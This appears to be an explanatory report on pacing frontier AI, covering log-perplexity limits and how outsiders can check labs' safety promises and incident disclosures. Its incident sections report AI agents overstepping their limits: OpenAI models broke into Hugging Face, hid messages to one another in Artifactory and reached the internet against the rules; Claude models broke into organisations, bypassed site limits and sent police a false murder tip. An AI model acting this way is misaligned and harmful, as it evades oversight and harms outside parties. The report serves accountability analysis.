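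Another approach is to limit what labs do with their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, during a temporary pause, companies could be required to use all their compute for inference, meaning running existing models. Nobody would then need to score a model's capability. But RL also consists largely of running a model, so a lab could label a model's attempts at training tasks as inference unless the rule required the work to be for outside customers.

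### Benchmark indexes and dangerous-capability tests

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model's chance of success at a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−gap), so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The index can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks if the sets overlap enough to link them. Anthropic used the index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, with internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so outsiders could recompute only the public part.

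An index is good for comparing models but awkward as a limit. Each additional unit means the same change in the odds of success on test questions, but there is no reason to expect it to mean the same increase in danger. The tests also have to be replaced as models improve. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, and that it would make little sense to give those old models most modern benchmarks.

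The score of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) also depends on how much the tester spends on running it. Suppose an agent completes 40% of a set of tasks at $10 per task and 60% at $1,000. A rule that no model may exceed 50% must then specify a budget, or a lab that wanted to stay under the limit would test at $10. METR (2026) describes two ways of reporting such results. The tester can keep spending until the score levels off, which doesn't work if the score keeps rising, or can set a target score and report the lowest cost of reaching it. The second suits a limit better, because many dangers depend on price. Anthropic's threshold for automated research already has roughly this form, since a model meets it if it could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

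Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what people are worried about, and most safety frameworks rely on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which developers first work out how a particular harm could occur, usually with experts in the field, then run structured tests and analyse the results. It notes that the tests vary greatly in cost and strength of evidence. Anthropic's ranged from quick, cheap biology tests to a large, expensive laboratory trial.

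Poor elicitation, which Anthropic found in some of its tests in 2024, can also hide an ability. A lab can test only for dangers it has thought of, and Pachocki gives this as a reason to track something more general. He expects the next generation of models to have new abilities, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

### How log-perplexity works

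A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score the model, a tester takes a text that was not in its training data, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding text)

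N is the number of tokens, ln is the natural logarithm, and L is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e^L. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so their average, L, is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.23. Roughly, predicting each token was as uncertain as choosing between 2.23 equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

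In November 2026 OpenAI published these figures for its own models, going back to GPT-3.5. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, as the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) does when explaining the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The third column gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
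|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: productive reasoning in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Small steps compound over many tokens. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, so over 1,000 tokens the better model gives the correct text a probability e^150 (about 10⁶⁵) times higher.

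Pachocki favors the measure because it has stayed useful while everything else changed. Research teams have worked to lower it for years, and each large drop has brought abilities that nobody had trained for directly. Unlike compute, it also reflects better algorithms. That matters more as AI contributes to pretraining research, where Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in quick succession are conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI's chart already shows a steep acceleration in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

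The link between a particular loss and a particular ability is much less certain. OpenAI drew it afterwards, from a handful of models. thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. thezvi adds that nearly everything about AI improves over time, so loss could fall at the same time as mathematical ability jumps without explaining much of the jump. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is therefore an extrapolation, and a limit placed there would be a precaution against unknown abilities.

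### What log-perplexity misses

Log-perplexity's largest gap is that it doesn't capture the benefit of reasoning. The test scores the model's immediate guess at each token of a fixed text, so the model can't work anything out first. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in written steps drastically increases what a model can do without changing its log-perplexity.

OpenAI's own chart illustrates that gap. According to thezvi, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nearly all its progress came from training after pretraining (GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception). Someone enforcing a limit on log-perplexity would have seen almost none of that progress. A lab could exploit the gap by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and putting the rest of its effort into RL. It might also dispute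 where pretraining ends, since newer methods can, as Pachocki says, blur the line between training phases.

The measure rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that it will therefore not always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, while a second answers 80% correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. The first model is more accurate, but its average loss is higher (0.69 against 0.50) because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

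Labs normally want a low loss, but a lab close to a limit could also get round it by distorting its model's probabilities to make the loss look high. If the first model stated a well-judged 90%, its loss would be 0.33, so the distortion more than doubles the loss without changing any answers. A tester with access to the model could correct for this by readjusting the probabilities before scoring, but a tester who only received a number from the lab could not.

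Even a perfect model couldn't predict text completely, so a model's loss is the sum of its avoidable error and a minimum, or floor, that nobody knows. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have cut the avoidable error roughly in half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and a further drop to 0.68 would halve it again. If the floor were 0.30, the same two drops would cut it by only about 25% and 17%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, a regulator who saw the curve flatten could relax just as small gains began to matter more.

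### Why outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's figures

To recompute the figures, an outsider would need the test text and the base models, which are the networks as they stand after pretraining. OpenAI keeps both private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out from training. Private code suits this purpose because rivals are unlikely to have trained on it. If OpenAI published it, later models could be trained on it, which would make the test useless.

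But outsiders then have to trust OpenAI on several points. They cannot tell whether newer models trained on more of OpenAI's other code. That code presumably resembles the test text, so training on it could lower the loss without making a model better at anything else. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how the loss was measured. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. The choice of code as the test text also affects the results. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models trained on.

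Comparing labs is harder because they may use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* notes that one can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. Longer tokens are usually harder to guess, but a text contains fewer of them. Suppose that, on the same text, Lab A reports a loss of 0.76 per token with tokens that average 4 bytes (a byte is about one character of English or code), and Lab B reports 0.91 with tokens that average 5 bytes. Lab A has the lower loss per token, but Lab B has the lower loss per byte (0.91 ÷ 5 = 0.182, compared with 0.76 ÷ 4 = 0.190), so Lab B's model predicts the text better.

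Labs can fix this by reporting the loss per byte, usually in bits, which also requires dividing by ln 2. Lab A then scores 0.274 bits per byte and Lab B 0.263. The same correction may matter within OpenAI's chart, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi worries that the chart may not adjust for this. If it doesn't, and the newer tokens are longer, the per-token figures understate the progress since GPT-4.

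Microsoft is the only other company to have published a comparable figure. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's text and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Other labs can't count on the same access. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a special case, and Exame notes that Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud partner. MAI-Base-2 is one of the few models for which the public has both the loss and enough detail to estimate the compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's whole chart redrawn against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement comes from better methods and how much from more compute.

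### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposed limits that would hold until labs reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles. OpenAI now proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It would use perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

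Two of the most important parts, a first limit and a date, are missing. Pachocki set neither, as PYMNTS reported, and the November 30 text didn't supply them. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair today, since nothing binds OpenAI, but it would be too harsh on a finished version, because a limit that labs can raise only after reaching a stated milestone still holds them back until they reach it.

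The first principle concerns how smart AI becomes relative to people, but log-perplexity has no human reference point, and more detail might not solve that problem. Nobody knows what score on OpenAI's code would correspond to human intelligence, let alone to twice that. Log-perplexity fits the second principle better, because successive thresholds need only an agreed order.

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity scores depend on the tokenizer, the vocabulary and the test data, and that good text prediction does not track real-world risk closely. He would test whether a model completes tasks, respects the limits on its access and behaves safely in isolated environments. The tokenizer problem has a known fix. The objection about risk is stronger, since two labs could start from equally good base models and build very different agents. But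 O'Shei's tests can't cover abilities nobody has thought of, which is the gap Pachocki wants to fill. Neither OpenAI text proposes using perplexity alone.

Supporters mostly defend something more modest than a hard limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around in many possible schemes. Another METR employee, speaking personally, was unsure it was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. thezvi wants every lab to publish its scores even if nobody can compare them across companies yet, since the trend across a lab's own models matters most at first. This would help anyone checking promises, because a lab's scores over time, measured on a fixed text with a fixed method, could show that its pretraining had sped up just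 after it promised to slow down.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on speed. In September, Amodei called for limits on the rate of unchecked progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people). But a speed limit also needs a quantity to measure, and thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations without having named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Log-perplexity would measure speed poorly near its lower limit, where a steady fall could hide accelerating progress.

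Agreement may take a while. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed. It predicted that the company would find pacing hard to do and harder to agree on with its rivals.

### What a common test set would fix

Suleyman has said that comparing labs will require different evaluation datasets, and probably bits per byte. An independent body could assemble a large private collection of recent text and code, score every lab's base model on it and report the results in bits per byte. Tokenizers would then no longer distort the comparison, and no lab could choose text that suited its model. The body could also rerun disputed scores, correct distorted probabilities and make the collection large enough to settle doubts like Ord's.

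The body would have to decide where to run the test. Labs are unlikely to hand over their weights, which are their most valuable secret. If the body sent the text to the labs instead, they could keep a copy and train later models on it or, if they were nearing a limit, remove similar material from their training data. It would be better for the body's staff to run the test on the lab's computers and delete the text afterwards. The collection would also need replacing as its contents spread across the internet. Scores on each new version would not be comparable with earlier scores unless labs kept their old base models so that the body could score them on both versions.

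Even on a shared text, results would depend on what each model trained on. A lab that specialises in code would look stronger on a collection full of code than on one full of novels, so labs would dispute the mixture. A shared text would not reveal the floor either, or anything a model gains from RL and reasoning. To cover those, the body would also have to test the finished agents at stated budgets.

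The scores could not show whether a lab had submitted its best model. To check that, someone would need to see the lab's training records.

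## Which published documents test which promises

Few outsiders see a lab's training records, so most checks start from what the lab publishes. The two main documents are the system card, which describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards (Google calls its version a model card), and the risk report, which covers a lab's models together.

The checker should first find the wording of the promise in force on the day in question, then work out which document ought to exist if the lab kept its word and, before opening that document, write down what would count as a failure. The first risk report that Anthropic published under version 3 of its policy runs to more than 100 pages, and someone who reads it without a question in mind will probably learn little about whether the company kept its promises.

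It also helps to save a dated copy, because labs correct these documents after publishing them. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, gave wrong figures for one coding test. Anthropic (2025) corrected them on September 2, four weeks after publishing the right figures in an addendum for a later model. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, within three days, clarifying that it had red-teamed (attacked in search of weaknesses) one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. It listed both corrections at the front of the documents, but anyone who had relied on the earlier text would have had to check the documents again to find them.

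| Promise | Document | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the tests on each significant new model | System card | Compare its date with the first day the public could use the model | No card that day, or a card about a different model |
| Obey a stated threshold | System card, read beside the framework then in force | Find the level or score that the framework names | The lab released a model over the limit, or without the required safeguard |
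| Announce changes to the rules | Framework versions | Compare them line by line and set their dates beside releases | A weaker requirement that the changelog leaves out, or one that came just before it would have applied |
| Assess overall risk regularly | Risk reports | Count the months between reports, and compare the safeguards each one describes | A missed deadline, or a safeguard that disappears without comment |
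| Improve safeguards | Safety roadmap, with its old copies | Follow each goal from one copy to the next | A goal vanishes or gets easier with no reason given |
| Be open about incidents | Incident reports and the victims' own accounts | Set the event, its detection and its disclosure side by side | A long silence after detection, or a victim who went public first |
| Slow down, or put safety first | Securities filings | Compare spending plans and risk warnings with public statements | The company warns investors of a danger that it plays down elsewhere |

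A company that sells shares to the public can be held liable for misleading investors, so a warning in a securities filing deserves more weight than the same words in a blog post. But filings describe whole companies, so Alphabet's accounts reveal little about any one training run at Google DeepMind. A company could also spend more on chips while slowing its training, if it used most of the chips to serve customers.

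The evidence in a risk report stops some time before the report is published. In Anthropic's pilot report from 2025, the evidence stopped on August 20 and the company finished the text 67 days later, on October 26. Since July 2026 Anthropic has allowed itself at most 30 days between the end of the evidence and publication. Even so, a model that staff start using just after the evidence stops might not appear in a full report for about seven months, because Anthropic allows six months between reports plus those 30 days. The separate analysis that Anthropic owes for a significantly riskier internal model would come sooner. Anthropic has said that such models will always include any it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so an investigator can look for that use, which is more factual than Anthropic's opinion of the risk.

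### Late and missing system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card with it. Transformer noted that the announcement did not mention safety. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that critics believed Google had violated commitments it made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the card on April 16, about three weeks after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its international pledges.

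Whether Google broke its word depends on what "release" means. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) calls the model a preview and says that Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google could therefore argue that the June report was on schedule, whereas Fortune (2025) counted it as months late. That argument is hard to accept for the model card, because people could use the model from March and the risks to them and to others began then. The timing test should therefore run from first public access.

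OpenAI offered a different defence a few weeks later, when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been fair, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. But if a promise covers only "frontier" or "significant" models and the lab decides which models those are, a missing card doesn't by itself prove that the lab broke its promise. The checker first has to argue that the model was capable enough for the promise to cover it.

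By 2026, disputes were more often about whether a card described the right model. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a group that tracks labs' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with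 its own card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven. The argument doesn't depend on it, because the framework's trigger is a rise in performance, and the score rose a great deal whichever model was used. Some of the gap presumably comes from the longer reasoning. Google may well have run the extra evaluations. If so, it kept its promise to evaluate, and leaving the public without the results for a week of use is a smaller failing than skipping the tests. The published documents don't show whether Google ran them.

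A system card published on time can still contain evidence that a lab broke a promise. The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes, rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, so a reader can go straight to checking whether OpenAI's safeguards matched that level. The same comparison can be made for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, its first model at that level. According to Gallagher, OpenAI writes in the introduction to the model's safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that safeguards against misalignment were meant to apply only to models that also showed long-range autonomy, which it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside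 critics found no ambiguity in the wording. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing the concession, but on its reading, an ability it couldn't measure would never trigger those safeguards.

xAI made the comparison much simpler by putting a number in its framework. In August 2025 it set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the framework contained that exemption, this is about as clear a breach as published documents can reveal. It took a reader two numbers and no inside knowledge, which may be one reason that labs prefer thresholds without numbers.

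### Comparing framework versions

Labs usually publicize new promises more than changes that weaken old ones, so the checker should compare the texts themselves. They can put all versions on one timeline with the lab's major releases, then look closely at anything that changed shortly before a release.

For example, Anthropic eased the security standard for its ASL-3 safeguards eight days before the standard first applied to a release. Under version 2.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from March 31, 2025, the standard covered theft of the model's weights by every kind of insider except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. On May 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4,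 the first model it released under ASL-3.

Anthropic made this change in a footnote and called it minor, but it also explained the reason in the changelog and published a redline, a copy with the altered words marked. The dates fit two explanations. Anthropic may have found that it was about to miss the standard and lowered it. Or, while preparing for ASL-3, it may have examined the standard closely for the first time and concluded that it called for protection with little bearing on the risk. Deciding between them would require Anthropic's internal security assessments from that spring.

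Redlines are less useful for the largest changes. Anthropic's web page has them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, so readers have to compare those two with earlier versions by hand. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that removed the general pause clause.

A lab's summaries can also leave things out. In the changelog inside version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, because it thought keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. The summary on the web page omits the dropped commitment but mentions the looser one that Anthropic adopted instead, to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's descriptions of version 3.1 also differ slightly. On the web page, it says that neither of the two main updates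 significantly changes the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the definition of the automated research threshold.

Anthropic now promises to publish each new version of its RSP on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences. An unlogged change would therefore be a breach, and an archived copy of the old text would be enough to prove it. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the RSP. A reader who compares only RSP versions will miss any changes to that framework.

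### Dating an incident

To judge whether a lab reported an incident promptly, the checker needs four dates: when the incident happened, when the lab noticed, when the lab told those affected and when it told the public. The table uses OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also uses AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) for a false tip that a Claude model sent to the police.

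| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Lab noticed | Lab told those affected | Lab told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of the three reached by July 30) | July 30 |
| Claude sends a false tip about a murder | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

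OpenAI looks quick if its response is measured from July 19, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, because it linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, following The Wall Street Journal, counted from the break-in. Both intervals matter because a lab can't report something it hasn't noticed, but judging only the time from detection to disclosure would make a lab with poor monitoring look as good as one that caught the problem within an hour.

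The date OpenAI first noticed is also debatable. Its agents had been using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as an improvised message board since May. Around May 26 an internal team saw some of this activity and some disallowed internet access. On June 27 an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were probing the network, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5 responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The next day agents began reaching the internet again.

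After those three warnings, the public waited about 56, 24 and 16 days to be told. Because none of the warnings concerned Hugging Face, a promise to report break-ins at other companies would not yet have applied, but a promise to report escapes from a sealed environment would have. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

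The first public account, on July 21, included none of that history. In it, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) described the details as still arriving piecemeal. The May and June warnings came out only in the technical report. Some of this delay is normal, since an investigation takes time and a lab that waited for certainty would disclose much later. But a check based only on the first post would be incomplete.

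Comparing the accounts can also reveal details that one of them lacks. On July 28 OpenAI wrote that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. The technical report adds that OpenAI found another version from the same model family still running and shut it down on July 29. Both statements can be true, but the first made the shutdown sound more complete.

Hugging Face's evidence supports the central dates fairly well. The company disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and an account that the agents had used to store stolen material. The July 19 detection date rests mainly on OpenAI's statements.

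Anthropic was slower with the false tip, taking 72 days to notice it and another nine to tell the police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable". It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, implying that it had seen someone near the scene. The instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police hadn't noticed the tip either, but they found it afterwards in the site's records, marked as spam, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*. Those records independently confirm that the tip was submitted, while the September 28 date comes from Anthropic.

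After OpenAI's disclosure, and five days after the tip, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which it found the three break-ins. In September it published the results of a far larger search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found the tip only after that, presumably because it had been looking for break-ins in the earlier searches. So when a lab reports that a review found only a few incidents, readers first need to know what the lab was looking for.

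### What the documents leave out

A system card lists the tests that a lab ran and chose to report. Someone who knows the field can notice that an expected test is missing, but can't tell whether the lab skipped it or ran it and disliked the result. Comparing cards for successive models helps a little, because it shows when a lab has stopped reporting a test, though not which tests the lab has never reported. If a test appears in three cards and not in the fourth, the lab ought to explain why.

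Weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities are even harder to spot, because they don't show in the score alone. Readers need to know how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, how much the lab spent on each task, and whether the testers removed its training to refuse. If the card gives none of these details, a reassuring score deserves little weight. Labs have also had a motive to test less thoroughly. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, describing an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders have no good way to confirm or refute that from the published reports.

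Models that a lab never releases are the largest gap. System cards accompany releases, so there was no card to look for when OpenAI's research prototype broke into Hugging Face. Most of the public learned that the model existed because it had attacked another company. Anthropic's incident reports likewise mention an internal test model that broke into a real company's application and an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form. Labs do sometimes disclose such models voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August with its warning about Astra, and Anthropic's risk reports must cover the riskiest ones. But in each case the lab decides which internal models are dangerous enough to mention. (Organisations that score labs on their published documents inherit all these gaps.)

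### When secrecy is reasonable

Labs have decent reasons for leaving some of this out. A precise account of how a lab guards its weights would help someone steal them, and a detailed biology test could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also permits redactions for legal duties, personal privacy and intellectual property, which includes its training methods.

Security is a strong reason to withhold specifics but a weak reason to withhold anything more general. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned protections, which included requiring several people to authorise access to the model weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. It kept the list high-level to avoid compromising its defences, but the list was still detailed enough for an outsider to ask later whether each protection existed.

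The risk of misuse is often a reason to delay publishing details rather than to keep them secret permanently. OpenAI could describe in some detail how the agents had exploited flaws in Artifactory once it had told the software's maker about them. The organisations harmed also have a claim to privacy. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations' names confidential at their request, to protect their systems. In July, Anthropic had held back most of its transcripts for a similar reason, but promised to publish a lightly redacted one within a week and more when it could. A checker can note such a promise and later see whether it was kept.

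Competition is the broadest of these reasons, because almost anything about a model could interest a rival. It justifies withholding a training method but is a poor reason to withhold a safety test result, and readers can't tell when a lab has applied it too broadly. Anthropic's first risk report under version 3 contains an appendix whose title is redacted, so the public can't tell what it is about. Anthropic aims to justify each redaction briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. For its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the hidden text to technical staff and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, and it asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. This review is more useful to the public if the reviewers may publish their answer.

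These reasons don't apply to much of what a checker needs. Labs could name the tests they ran and the person who approved the release, and give the number of attempts and the budget for each task, without helping a thief or a terrorist. Rivals would learn something about a lab's pace from the date its staff began using a model, but the lab could publish that date three months late and a checker could still use it.

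## Scoring companies from public evidence

One reader can check a company's documents against a single promise, but comparing a dozen companies takes a team and a consistent method. The makers of a scorecard write a list of questions, called indicators, to apply to every company. They look for the answers in what each company has published and combine the results into a percentage or a letter grade. Four scorecards cover most of what the leading labs have promised. One covers the White House commitments, one the wording of safety frameworks, one safety practice in general, and one openness.

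### What companies could show for their White House promises

By mid-2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Apple, had signed the White House commitments of July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and they stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, so the scores don't cover models or policies released since.

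The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The table gives the mean for each commitment and the scores of four labs.

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team its models | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
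| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Watermark audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

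Weight security had the worst result, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. One of its three indicators shows how the scoring worked. The White House text says that companies will limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". OpenAI got a 1 because it had described AccessManager, a service that controls what its staff can access, including model weights. Anthropic had described tools for managing access but had not specifically said that they restricted access to weights, so it got a 0. That point was worth a third of Anthropic's mark for weight security and 3.3 percentage points of its total.

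Anthropic may have guarded its weights as tightly as OpenAI did. Its score of 0 is based on a 2023 document, and in October 2024 it published a plan to require several people to authorise access to the weights. The plan doesn't show that Anthropic had put this into practice, so the 0 is defensible, but the difference between it and OpenAI's 1 is too small to show that OpenAI was more secure.

Other indicators left even more to judgement. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues mostly blame the wording of the commitments, which include vague phrases such as "protecting children". Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse material.

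Some companies had already judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had also asked the seven original signatories about their progress a year after they signed. Six replied, and the resulting article broadly agrees with the study.

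Even a perfect score would reveal nothing about controlled scaling, because the White House commitments contain no condition for stopping.

### How much the safety frameworks commit to

Safety frameworks do contain such conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, grades the text of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, it checks whether a framework pairs a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous with a measurable standard that the safeguards must then meet, and whether the company commits to pause if the safeguards fall short. Each of the 780 scores has a written reason, so a company can dispute its scores individually.

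Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the scale is very demanding, since older industries took decades to develop the practices that would earn 100%. The study also gives a fairer benchmark, the peer ceiling, which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework. That framework would score 54%, so the median lab could triple its score by copying commitments its rivals have already made.

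| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

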